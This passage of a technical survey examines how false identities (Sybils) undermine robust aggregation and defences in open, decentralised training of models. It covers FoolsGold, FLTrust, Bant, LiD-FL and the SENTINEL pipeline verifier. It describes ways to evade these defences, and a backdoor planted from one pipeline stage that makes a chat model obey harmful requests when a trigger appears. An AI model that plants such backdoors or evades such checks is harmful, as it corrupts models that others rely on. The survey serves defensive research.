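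Attackers who can rejoin cheaply can also exploit one of BTARD's safeguards. Any worker can have another removed, but is then removed too. On a closed list, this is safe as long as attackers are a minority. If one of the seven attackers removes an honest worker, six of the remaining 14 workers are attackers, and their share falls from 43.8 to 42.9 percent. If the attacker can immediately replace each lost identity, all seven remain. Nine such exchanges remove all nine honest workers and require the attacker to obtain nine new keys.

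An attacker also doesn't need to keep its majority for long if members can vote each other out. Gorbunov and colleagues discuss this danger for their own newcomers too. Suppose 25 false identities outvote 24 honest workers just long enough to expel 20 of them. The attacker can then give up 20 of its own identities, because the remaining five still outnumber the four honest workers left. If each identity costs ongoing rent, the attacker pays for 25 only briefly and for five after that. The expelled workers have to apply for readmission to a network that the attacker controls.

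### The case that attackers are rare

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier research on attacks against federated learning assumed attackers who don't exist in practice. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without their data leaving them, usually under the control of one company. Google's keyboard app, for example, learns from what people type on their phones. Earlier papers commonly assumed that 20 to 50 percent of participants were malicious. The app has about a billion installations, so even 25 percent would mean 250 million phones.

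They put the realistic share at no more than 0.1 percent for attackers who only tamper with the data on a device, and 0.01 percent for attackers who break into the device and write its updates themselves. An attacker of the second kind has to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large network of hacked ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker then has to avoid detection while the company keeps changing its software. They point out that anyone with the skill to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

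At those shares, even plain averaging did reasonably well. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 percent when 0.1 percent of devices fed in bad data, and to 82.9 percent when 0.01 percent sent malicious updates. Malicious updates did more harm on a set of handwritten characters, where accuracy fell from 83.4 to 73.4 percent. With robust rules, attacks by 1 percent of devices mostly lowered accuracy by less than one point. Limiting the length of each update worked about as well as the elaborate rules.

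These results concern networks where identities are expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the company already has adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They write that if somebody can run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning.

The number of honest participants matters as much as the price of an identity. To make up a quarter of a network that has a billion honest phones, an attacker must add about 333 million phones, which cost $8.3 billion at $25 each. Against 24 honest workers, the attacker needs only eight identities to reach a quarter, for $200, or 24 to reach half, for $600. Even matching the 330 honest machines in the Agora run would cost only $8,250 at that price. An open training run therefore can't rely on the low attacker percentages from phone networks, even if each identity costs as much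 as a cheap phone. When attackers are rare, a simple limit on update length may be enough, so work on admission could help open training more than work on a cleverer aggregation rule.

### What tests of resources can establish

The natural response is to make each identity prove something before the network accepts it. Douceur analyzed the limits of this approach in 2002. In his model, machines that know nothing about each other communicate through a shared network, and an honest machine has to decide which identities to accept. It can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or endorsements from identities it has already accepted. Douceur examined the last two options without a trusted agency.

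An honest machine that tests identities itself can only test their resources, because two identities can show that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. Douceur gives three examples. The tester can ask for replies within a short interval, which uses up communication capacity. It can have each identity store a large amount of random data and later ask for excerpts. Or it can set a puzzle by picking a random number and asking for text that, when combined with the number, has a hash (a short digital fingerprint) ending in a given number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work of finding an answer, while checking one takes a single calculation.

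If a party has $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest machine the network wants to admit, it can pass any such test $\rho$ times. If the entry requirement is one consumer graphics card, someone with 24 cards can pose as 24 workers. Even a perfect test measures the hardware behind a group of identities, not the number of people. Raising the requirement to four cards cuts the attacker to six identities but also shuts out every honest volunteer who owns fewer than four.

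The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise one machine can pass the test as the first identity, free its processor, pass again as the second, and repeat this indefinitely. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* compares its design with a voting scheme that requires five seconds of processor time for each new identity. One processor can produce 24 identities in two minutes under that scheme.

Storage is a partial exception, since a tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails to produce them. But the test works only if it fills most of a machine's disk, leaving little space for anything else.

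For computation, the usual remedy is to test everybody repeatedly. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) calls this resource burning, and says its main drawback is that honest participants keep using resources even when nobody is attacking. The paper seeks schemes in which honest participants use fewer resources in total than the attacker, even when members come and go quickly. Such tests can restore the kind of bound that robust aggregation needs. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) describes the aim as a membership list that includes every honest identity and gives an attacker with a fraction $\alpha$ of the computing power at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the places.

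If a network accepts any newcomer that $q$ existing members vouch for, no machine has to test everybody, but an attacker with $q$ identities inside can vouch for an unlimited number of others that have no resources behind them. With $q = 5$, a single attacker with six times the resources of the weakest member can always do this, because it can get its first five identities in by passing the ordinary test.

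Even an attacker with the weakest possible machine can get more than one identity accepted if members test newcomers at different times. With 24 honest members and $q = 4$, the attacker shows one identity to the first four members while they are testing, a second to the next four, and so on. Each of the six identities collects four genuine vouchers, so every member accepts all six, and they make up a fifth of the enlarged network. With $q = 2$, the attacker gets 12 identities, a third of the total.

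Douceur concludes that if each faulty party can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a fraction $\phi$ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction $\phi/g$ of faulty parties. This limit is conservative because the false identities also enlarge the total. Counting them in the total raises the limit to $\phi/(\phi + g(1-\phi))$. With $g = 6$, a network that nominally tolerates one half ($\phi = 1/2$) tolerates only one faulty party in twelve by the first formula and one in seven by the second.

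These results don't apply when a trusted central authority issues identities, because it can use information from outside the network. It can check a passport, sign a contract or visit a building before issuing one credential per person or company. The authority can be less obvious. A system that limits identities per network address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and one that checks a key built into a chip relies on the manufacturer. Douceur warned that a system can break if its designers overlook this dependence and the authority changes its practices for unrelated reasons. An authority also becomes a single point of failure. In their hospital network design, Tertulino and colleagues assume that the credential issuer is honest and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

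### Why something scarce has to take the place of identities

Douceur asked how to keep false identities out. Several years later, Bitcoin let anyone have as many identities as they like but tied influence to computing power. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that some such substitute for keeping false identities out is necessary for Byzantine agreement, a basic task in which every participant starts with a 0 or a 1 and all the honest ones must end up with the same answer. If everybody started with the same value, that value must be the answer.

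If parties can use unlimited identities and nothing else restricts them, no protocol can provide the guarantee, however small the fraction of dishonest *parties*. This holds even if messages always arrive on time, everyone stays online and the protocol has a list of the parties, as long as it has no way to tell which identities belong to whom.

The proof compares three situations. Take 101 parties.

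1. One party is dishonest and the other 100 all start with 0. The dishonest one pretends to be 100 further participants that start with 1. Every real honest party has to answer 0.
2. Two parties are dishonest and the other 99 start with 1. The first dishonest party pretends to be 99 participants with 0 and one with 1, and the second behaves like an honest participant with 0. The 99 honest parties have to answer 1.
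3. Everything is as in the second situation, except that the party behaving like an honest participant with 0 really is honest.

In all three situations, the network carries messages from 100 apparent participants with 0 and 100 with 1. In the third, the honest party with 0 sees the same messages as in the first, so it answers 0. The other 99 honest parties see the same messages as in the second, so they answer 1. The honest parties disagree, so the protocol fails with a single dishonest party among 101.

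The argument closely resembles the one with two equal camps that limits robust aggregation to one half. In that argument, attackers had to be half of the participants to supply one of the camps, but with free identities a single party can supply a whole camp. A training network with a trusted server doesn't have to solve Byzantine agreement, but its server faces the same difficulty if it can judge identities only by what they send.

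The proof works because the dishonest party needs no extra resources to run imaginary participants. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conclude that any useful limit on attackers must apply to something "scarce and costly to acquire" rather than to the number of participants. They distinguish external resources such as computing power, which a protocol can't observe directly, from resources such as stake, which appear in the protocol's own records. In their model of Bitcoin, a party with five units of computing power can divide its attempts among any number of identities, but those attempts can use only five units in total per time step.

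A limit on resources doesn't bring back everything that a fixed membership offers. How much it brings back depends on what the protocol knows about who is currently taking part:

| Setting | What the protocol knows | Example | Attackers' share of the resource, if messages arrive on time | With unpredictable delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | nothing | Bitcoin | below 1/2 | no guarantee |
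| Dynamically available | a list of identities, of which some are active | Ouroboros | below 1/2 | no guarantee |
| Quasi-permissionless | a list on which every honest identity is active | Algorand | below 1/2 | below 1/3 |

"No guarantee" applies even if there are no attackers, because a protocol can't distinguish members who have left from members whose messages are late. The figure of one half for Bitcoin's setting refers to protocols that succeed with high probability. *Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources* (2025) notes in its summary of this work that no protocol without randomness can solve Byzantine agreement in that setting, even with limits on resources.

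### The splitting test

If influence is to depend on a resource, the next thing to choose is the formula that turns one into the other. Let $w(r)$ be the influence of an identity that holds an amount $r$ of the resource. A party with $a + b$ units can keep them under one identity and get $w(a+b)$, or divide them between two and get $w(a) + w(b)$. Its share of the total rises with its own influence, so splitting gains it nothing only if

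$$w(a+b) \ge w(a) + w(b)$$

for all amounts $a$ and $b$. Here is what happens to a party with ten units under some common choices:

| Influence of an identity | One identity with 10 units | Ten identities with 1 unit each | Does splitting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 | 10 | yes |
| Square root of the resource | 3.2 | 10 | yes |
| Proportional, but capped at 2 | 2 | 10 | yes |
| Proportional | 10 | 10 | no difference |
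| Square of the resource | 100 | 10 | no, it loses |

Equal votes fail the test, as do square-root weights and caps. Designers may choose square-root weights or caps to stop large participants from dominating. These rules restrain a large participant that uses one identity, but an unscrupulous one can avoid the restraint by splitting into several.

When influence is proportional to a resource, dividing the resource among several identities leaves its owner's total influence unchanged. Making influence equal to the square of the resource reduces the total influence of anyone who splits, but it also encourages people to merge. Two parties with five units each have a combined influence of 50 separately and 100 if they pool. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) finds the same pattern in rules for sharing mining rewards. Proportional sharing is proof against both false identities and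 collusion, while sharing by squares is proof only against false identities. The same trade-off applies to the Bittensor runs that pay workers by the square of their score.

When every identity that passes an entry test gets an equal vote, an attacker can gain a larger share of the votes than of the hardware. Suppose the test requires one graphics card, and 24 honest workers have four cards each but use one identity each. They have 24 votes and 96 cards. An attacker with 24 cards can create an identity for each card and also get 24 votes, which is half of the votes with a fifth of the hardware. Honest workers could split their cards among identities too, but the network would then in effect be using voting proportional to hardware.

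Changing how equal votes are counted won't solve this. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that, when voters may have any preferences, no such rule can also treat all options alike and ensure that nobody does worse by taking part. A rule that doesn't treat all options alike can meet the other two conditions. For example, a network could keep its current model unless every identity votes to replace it. Extra names give no advantage under that rule, but any one attacker can block every replacement.

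When influence is proportional to resources, the formula for $s$ still applies if $h$ is the honest workers' total resources instead of their number. To reach half in the last example, the attacker needs 96 cards of its own, however many identities it uses. The guarantee again depends on something that costs money, although a party that already owns 96 cards needs no false identities.

All of this assumes that each unit of the resource counts only once. If a party can show the same card under two identities, it gets a weight of $w(r) + w(r)$ for a resource of $r$, and even proportional influence fails. Douceur's requirement of simultaneous tests addresses this problem, and the phone numbers shared among five accounts are an example of it. A network that weights workers by a resource also needs a way to tell whether two identities are showing the same unit of it.

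## Can a better aggregation rule survive a dishonest majority?

Robust aggregation fails at one half because the server can't tell which of two equal groups is honest, such as when five workers send 0 and five send 1. Researchers have tried three approaches that might get around this without changing who may join. The server might detect false identities by their similar behavior, test updates on its own data, or return both 0 and 1 instead of a single answer. Each approach has test results in which attackers outnumber honest workers.

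### Looking for identities that behave alike

An attacker with many identities usually wants the same thing from all of them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, built a rule called FoolsGold on this observation, and they examined it further in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020). It is meant for targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants one particular mistake, such as a model that reads every 1 as a 7. The rule compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In each round the server takes these steps:

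1. It adds up everything each worker has sent so far. Single updates are noisy, and the total gives a better idea of where a worker is trying to take the model.
2. It computes the similarity between every pair of totals, counting mainly the weights that matter most to the model's output.
3. If worker B has a closer match somewhere than worker A has, it scales down A's similarity to B. This "pardoning" protects an honest worker that happens to resemble a group of false identities.
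4. It scores each worker as 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, then rescales the scores so that the best one is 1.
5. It converts scores to weights with a steep curve. At the default setting, a score below about 0.38 gives a weight of zero and a score above about 0.62 gives full weight.

Suppose the totals of two false identities have a similarity of 0.98, and an honest worker's total has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Pardoning cuts the 0.3 to 0.09, so the honest worker scores 0.91 and gets full weight, while the false identities score 0.02 and get none. Without the steep curve, each false identity would keep a weight of about 0.02, and a thousand of them would count as much as 20 honest workers.

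Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and up to nine false identities that labelled 1s as 7s. Plain averaging failed once the false identities outnumbered the one honest worker that held 1s. Multi-Krum did especially badly, even when set to the true number of attackers. Honest workers held different digits, so their updates differed more than those of the false identities, and Multi-Krum discarded the honest ones. FoolsGold withstood all nine false identities. It also withstood 990 against ten honest workers, but not when the researchers removed the steep curve.

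FoolsGold can work without an honest majority or an estimate of how many attackers there are, but only if false identities send updates that resemble each other more than honest workers' updates do, and every class appears in the clean data of at least one honest worker.

An attacker can break the first condition on purpose. Suppose two false identities each want to push the model one unit in some direction. One adds three units of an irrelevant change to its update, and the other subtracts the same three units. The irrelevant parts cancel in the sum, so the model still moves two units in the attacker's direction, but the two updates have a similarity of −0.8. On MNIST, this attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the weights and failed when it compared only the most influential tenth. When it compared only the top hundredth, honest workers began to look like false identities, and accuracy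 fell. The fix requires knowing which weights are irrelevant, which is fairly easy for a one-layer model of digits on a black background. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compare only the final layer and leave the rest to future work.

A patient attacker can also compute the similarity between its identities, since it knows what they have all sent, and send poison only in rounds when that similarity is low. If that happens in a quarter of the rounds, it needs four identities to have the influence of one. Fung and colleagues accept that enough identities with a cautious enough threshold can defeat their rule. They point out that the attacker has to guess how many are enough, because it doesn't know how many honest workers there are or what data they hold. Where identities are free, however, the attacker can create many more than it expects to need.

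The rule can also penalize honest workers. In one test on network intrusion records, it mistook an honest worker for a lone attacker's accomplice. The risk looks greater in an open run where everyone trains on slices of the same text, because adding up many updates cancels honest workers' random errors and leaves the direction they share. Suppose each update has a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 3. The summed updates of two honest workers then have a similarity of about 0.1 after one round and about 0.92 after a hundred. If all workers are equally similar, rescaling restores them all to full weight. But if one worker sends updates unrelated to the rest, its score is 1 and the others' scores are 0.08, so that worker alone determines the combined update.

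Fung and colleagues tested honest workers who all had the same mix of data, and targeted attacks by five false identities succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But they ran most of their tests without using the history of updates, and in this test the attackers all shared a goal. They recommend adding Multi-Krum to their rule to defend against a lone attacker.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts the idea to networks without a server, where each node averages its model with those of its neighbours. In such a network, an attacker can place one false identity beside each honest node, so that no node has two to compare. In the paper's design, SybilWall, each node also sends its neighbours a signed record of the past models of another node, usually a nearby one. The neighbours use these records only for comparison and don't average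 them in.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse simulated 99 honest nodes with at most eight neighbours each. When every honest node had four false neighbours, SybilWall and FoolsGold seemed unaffected, while most of the other rules they tried failed. With one false neighbour per node, SybilWall contained the label-swapping attack, but a backdoor's success rate kept rising slowly through training. They suggest stopping training once accuracy levels off, before the backdoor becomes effective. On MNIST, attackers did better with fewer false identities, so SybilWall does remove the advantage of having many, but it doesn't stop a single attacker.

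SybilWall also assumes that every node has at least one honest neighbour, and that false identities bring the attacker no extra computing power. The second assumption is especially important because an attacker that can train a separate model for each identity can make them all look different. Werthenbach and Pouwelse mention click farms as a case where this could happen. The defence therefore relies on the attacker having limited hardware, but it does not measure hardware.

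### Testing updates on trusted data

A server with data of its own can ask whether an update improves the model, whatever the other workers sent. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score an update $u$ as

$$f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\|u\|^2$$

where $x$ is the current model, $f_r$ is its average error on a few examples, $\gamma$ is the step size, and the last term penalises large updates. The server draws new examples after the updates arrive, so that workers can't tailor their updates to them. It then drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

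Xie and colleagues describe Zeno as needing only one honest worker, but $b$, the number of updates it discards, must be at least the number of Byzantine workers. An attacker can therefore defeat Zeno the same way it would defeat a trimmed mean, by registering more identities than the operator allowed for. The operator could keep only the single best update, which meets this condition for any number of attackers as long as one worker is honest, but this would discard the work of all the other honest workers.

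In tests with 20 workers on CIFAR-10, Zeno trained better than the median and Krum when most workers were faulty. Molodtsov and colleagues later found a mistake in its proof. The server selects updates that do well on the sampled examples, so those examples no longer give a fair estimate of the new model's error.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, removed the need to guess the number of attackers. The server trains on a small "root dataset", typically 100 examples, to get a reference update $g_0$. Each worker's update $g_i$ gets a trust score $TS_i$, which is its cosine similarity to the reference, or zero if that is negative. The server shrinks or stretches every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes a weighted average:

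$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

An update that points away from the reference counts for nothing, and no update gains influence by being large.

Cao and colleagues tested this on six datasets with 30 to 100 workers, and designed an attack specifically against their own rule. Under that attack, FLTrust had error rates similar to those of plain averaging without attackers on all six datasets when 40 percent of workers were malicious, and on three of them when 60 percent were. The workers' contributions still reduced errors. On one version of MNIST, the error rate was 21 percent when the model was trained only on the server's 100 examples, and 5 percent with the workers' help.

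The result depends on how well the root dataset represents the task. A balanced CIFAR-10 root set draws 10 percent of its images from each of the ten classes. When Cao and colleagues raised one class to 60 percent of the set, the error rate under their attack rose from 20 to 68 percent. When that class made up 80 percent, the model did no better than chance, even with no attack.

Their theorem covers any number of malicious workers, on a simplified class of problems. Its bound on the error remaining after training shrinks as the root dataset grows and doesn't depend on the number of honest workers, so the guarantee comes entirely from the trusted data. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a hundred examples would guarantee very little for a model with billions of weights.

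In Bant, the 2026 method of Molodtsov and colleagues, the server holds a trial dataset and measures how much each update would reduce the model's error on it. A worker's weight is a running average of its share of the total improvement, so one unlucky batch doesn't wipe out an honest worker's weight. If an update increases the trial error, the server ignores it for that round, however much weight its sender has built up. The server doesn't need to be told how many attackers to expect. The proof requires one honest worker, and when workers' data differ, the analysis treats the server itself as one of the workers. A variant called SimBant compares the model's outputs after each worker's update with its outputs after the server's own update.

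They tried these rules on heart recordings from five hospitals and used 100 recordings from a separate public collection as the trial data. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 malicious | Random updates, 3 of 5 | Inner product manipulation, 4 of 5 |
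|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Bant's developers ran this comparison, so it may favor their methods. Even so, producing a working model when four of five hospitals are malicious is well beyond what any rule without trusted data can guarantee. FLTrust also collapsed in two of the columns, so success against a malicious majority on one dataset may not carry over to another.

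Someone has to hold the trusted data. Cao and colleagues envision a company doing this, such as Google asking its employees to type on its keyboard app. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies FLTrust with 1,000 images that the provider kept from an earlier stage of training on clean data. Ordinary text for a language model is easy to find, but someone still has to choose it, and Cao and colleagues warn that data collected from the internet may already be poisoned. The validator in the 2025 run of Lidin and colleagues put a similar approach into practice by testing updates on small batches of text, and the other participants also had to trust the party running the test. If several parties each test updates on their own data and disagree, the network needs a way to combine their results, and counting them equally brings back the problem of false identities.

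A small test set can also miss harmful updates. Suppose an update makes the model misbehave on one text in 10,000. A random sample of 500 texts has about a 5 percent chance of including one of them. A backdoor is harder to detect, because the attacker invents the trigger and clean data may not contain it at all. An update that plants a backdoor can also improve the model on ordinary examples, so it will score well on a test of average error.

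The evidence on how well these rules stop backdoors is mixed. With 20 percent of workers malicious, FLTrust kept the success rate of one backdoor attack to 3 percent or less on all six datasets, whereas the attack succeeded every time on several of them under plain averaging. But that attack relies on greatly enlarged updates, which FLTrust rescales by design. The attack Cao and colleagues built against their own rule aimed to raise overall error, as did the five attacks Molodtsov and colleagues describe. Fung and colleagues report that targeted poisoning by false identities "trivially" beat RONI, an older defence that also relies on a validation dataset. An attacker that stays close to the reference update while slowly adding a trigger would be a harder test than any of these.

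### Returning several models

With five workers sending 0 and five sending 1, a server that may return two answers can return both, and one of them is right. If only a fifth of the workers are honest, there can be five camps of equal size, and a list of five answers covers them all. Statisticians call this list-decodable learning. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *LiD-FL*, applied it to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of $q$ models and repeats five steps:

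1. It picks one model from the list and one worker, both at random.
2. The worker trains that model on its own data and sends back an update.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has $q+1$ entries.
4. Every worker votes for one model. Honest workers vote for the one with the lowest error on their own validation data.
5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

Suppose 20 of 100 workers are honest and the list has five models, so each vote is among six. If the honest workers agree on the best model, it gets 20 votes. To delete it, the attackers would need to give each of the other five at least 20 votes, or 100 in total, but they have only 80. In general, the list needs about $1/\gamma$ models, where $\gamma$ is the honest fraction.

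Liu and colleagues simulated 35 workers, 21 of them malicious, on a dataset of handwritten characters. The best model on LiD-FL's list reached 71 to 73 percent accuracy under all six attacks. Plain averaging, two kinds of median and a limit on update length all scored 5 percent or less under four of the six. When the malicious workers spread their votes at random over the worse models, LiD-FL's lowest result fell to 60 percent.

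The method is slow, because a round makes progress only if the server happens to pick both the best model and an honest worker. If a fifth of the workers are honest and the list holds five models, one round in 25 makes progress on average. Only one worker trains at a time, while all the others download and test models. Liu and colleagues suggest using robust aggregation to involve more workers per round, and report better results from a first experiment. For a model with tens of billions of weights, sending every new candidate to every worker would still be a serious obstacle.

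The proof also assumes that honest workers draw their data from the same source and can nearly always tell which model is best. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a list of five models, each honest worker's estimate of a model's error must be accurate at least 97 percent of the time. Otherwise, honest workers may split their votes, and the good model can lose.

The vote in step 4 gives each identity one vote. The server must know a lower limit for $\gamma$, but in an open network the attacker can push $\gamma$ below any limit the operator picks. With 24 honest workers and a list of five, an attacker with 125 false identities can give each of the other five models 25 votes, so the server deletes the honest workers' choice. The number of identities an attack requires grows only in proportion to the length of the list, and a longer list slows training further.

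Somebody then has to choose a model from the list. Liu and colleagues leave this to the users, who can test each model on their own data and keep the one they prefer. This gets around the limit for a hospital that wants a model for its own patients, since nobody else has to agree with its choice. But a project that wants to publish a single model has to choose one for everyone. If the participants vote, false identities can swing the result, and if a trusted party tests the models, the outcome depends on that party's data. A test of average error might even favour a model with a backdoor, since that model may be the best on the list in every other respect.

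### Where the limit still applies

Trusted data can help a server choose between two equally large groups of workers only if the data cover what the groups disagree about. Suppose the server holds 500 clean examples. Five workers send an update that improves the model on those examples, and five send one that improves it just as much but also plants a backdoor trigger. The server can't tell from those examples which update is better, so the argument for the limit of one half applies again.

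Bant's formula gives equal weights to workers whose updates bring equal improvements, so among such workers the number of identities matters as much as it did before. If 240 false identities and 24 honest workers each submit updates that bring the same improvement, the false identities supply 91 percent of the combined update, including whatever the attacker has hidden in it.

These rules protect ordinary performance without an honest majority, but they require a party that holds clean, representative data and whose verdict everyone else accepts. Behaviour that the data don't measure still depends on how many identities are honest.

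## What can false identities do where there is no vote to win?

Robust averaging limits the damage a small minority can do, but like other aggregation rules, it needs several reports on the same question, such as which way to move a given weight. Some ways of sharing the work don't produce such reports. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker. In shared reinforcement learning, workers write answers to questions and learn from each other's answers. In tests of these two settings, one hostile participant out of four was enough to change how the honest participants' models behave.

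### One bad stage in a pipeline

A pipeline splits the model into consecutive stages, so people can train a model too large for any one of their machines. The first worker runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second worker, and so on until the last stage measures the model's error. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each worker uses them to adjust its own layers. Agora and IOTA, a live network on Bittensor, both train this way.

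*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) explained that robust averaging doesn't work in a single pipeline because a worker gets its input from one predecessor and has nothing to compare it with. If the predecessor sends all zeros, that worker and every worker after it have to continue with zeros. Large networks run several copies of each stage, and a robust rule can combine the copies' weight updates. But *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the copies work on different batches, so their activations are supposed to differ and a median of them would be useless.

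Suppose a fraction $q$ of the identities is hostile and the network assigns workers to stages at random. A batch avoids the attacker only if all $S$ workers on its path are honest, so the chance that at least one is hostile is

$$1-(1-q)^S$$

| Hostile share of identities | False identities needed against 330 honest workers | At least one hostile stage out of 7 | At least one out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
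| 1% | 4 | 7% | 28% |
| 5% | 18 | 30% | 81% |
| 10% | 37 | 52% | 97% |

If the network picks a new path for every batch, these figures are also the share of batches that pass through the attacker's nodes. An attacker with a tenth of the identities would supply only a tenth of the reports in an average, but in a 32-stage pipeline it would handle at least one stage of nearly every batch.

### Checking what passes between stages

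One way to catch a bad stage is to do all the work twice and compare, as Lu and colleagues proposed. This halves the speed of training, and it fails when both workers belong to the same party. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, the company behind Agora, wanted to avoid the duplication. Their system, SENTINEL, routes everything that passes between stages through machines called verifiers:

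1. During a warm-up of about 1,000 steps, only trusted workers take part. The verifiers record a running average of the activations and gradients at each stage, and how far honest values usually stray from it.
2. After that, a verifier compares each worker's output with the running average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of numbers with the wrong sign. It keeps adjusting its thresholds so that only about 1 percent of normal values would trigger an alarm.
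3. If a worker triggers an alarm, the verifier warns the later stages, so that they don't blame honest workers for the bad input. On the way back it replaces the affected gradients with the stored average.
4. Five violations lead to a ban, and a deviation 100 times over the threshold leads to an immediate one. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters, with eight copies of each of 16 stages. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. When they sent zeros instead of activations and nobody checked, the model's final error was 11.76, against 3.82 without an attack. With SENTINEL, it was 3.81. SENTINEL completely missed four kinds of tampering with gradient signs, but these did little harm, leaving the error between 3.89 and 3.99. In general, the most damaging attacks were the easiest to catch. In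 a larger test, with 176 workers and a model of about 4 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the error was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

These results are good, but they require a lot of trust in the operator, who runs the verifiers, supplies the honest workers for the warm-up, and keeps the first and last stages in trusted hands. Dolatabadi and colleagues also recommend at least one trusted worker at every stage. Verifiers add little expense because they need no graphics card and cost about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. If volunteers ran the verifiers, the network would have to authenticate them, which the paper leaves to future work.

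SENTINEL also needs an honest majority at each stage. If more than half of the workers at a stage look abnormal, the verifier treats this as a natural change in the data, lets training continue and updates its averages. A party with most of the identities at one stage could therefore shift the standard the verifier applies to every worker there.

Small stages make such a local majority likely. The tests placed exactly two attackers among the eight workers at each stage. If the same number of attackers had been placed at random, the chance that at least one stage was at least half attackers would have been about 80 percent. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a bound on how many attackers random assignment can tolerate. For 16 stages and 99 percent confidence, the bound allows about 31 percent attackers if each stage has 100 copies, but none if each stage has eight.

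Coordination is another weak point. SENTINEL worked well as long as no more than about 60 percent of the attackers acted at the same moment, but beyond that it raised many more false alarms against honest workers. Independent vandals might rarely coordinate that closely. False identities with a single owner can do it every time. (SENTINEL did cope with attackers who all started together but used a random mix of methods.)

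### A backdoor from one stage

SENTINEL is meant to stop sabotage that ruins training, and its developers leave backdoors out of scope. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling a single intermediate stage. They split a one-billion-parameter chat model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and could not see the model's input or output text. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests whenever they included a certain trigger word.

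The finished model responded safely to 80 percent of harmful requests without the trigger and to 6 percent with it. Its error on the finance data was almost the same as after clean training, so the usual training curves would not have revealed the trigger. The researchers then gave the model further safety training, and the trigger still worked on about 60 percent of the harmful requests.

The experiment was small, and Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences. The attacker knew the starting model and which layers it would hold. Each stage also had only one worker. With several copies of the attacker's stage, averaging would presumably dilute the attacker's changes, and the number of copies the attacker ran would matter again.

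Later honest training can also wear away a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which the model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step, so there is nothing to average. In the paper's model, planting a backdoor takes a certain number of hostile steps, and an unbroken run of honest steps removes it. A hostile step before that run is complete restores the backdoor to full strength.

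How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on the attacker's share of the trainers. Suppose it takes 20 honest steps in a row to remove one. If a tenth of the trainers are hostile, it takes about 72 steps on average to get a run that long. If half are hostile, it takes about 2.1 million, so the backdoor is effectively permanent.

Seddik and colleagues add spot checks, and the owner chooses a trainer less often after it fails one. They prove that the attack's chance of success then falls toward zero, and report that checking only 10 percent of steps strongly suppresses the attack. But the proof takes the number of hostile trainers as given. The owner also has to keep the schedule and the end date secret, since an attacker who knew the end date could strike just before it. As with BTARD's bans, the penalty loses most of its effect if an offender can return under a new key.

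### Learning from other people's answers

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO, each answer's score is relative to the other answers to the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This training is easy to share over the internet because workers only need to exchange text. Each worker collects everyone's answers, scores them, and updates its own model.

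The weakness is that the whole answer gets a single score. A program that checks only the final result and the format will give full marks to a correct solution with something unwanted in the middle, and training then reinforces the entire answer, including the unwanted part.

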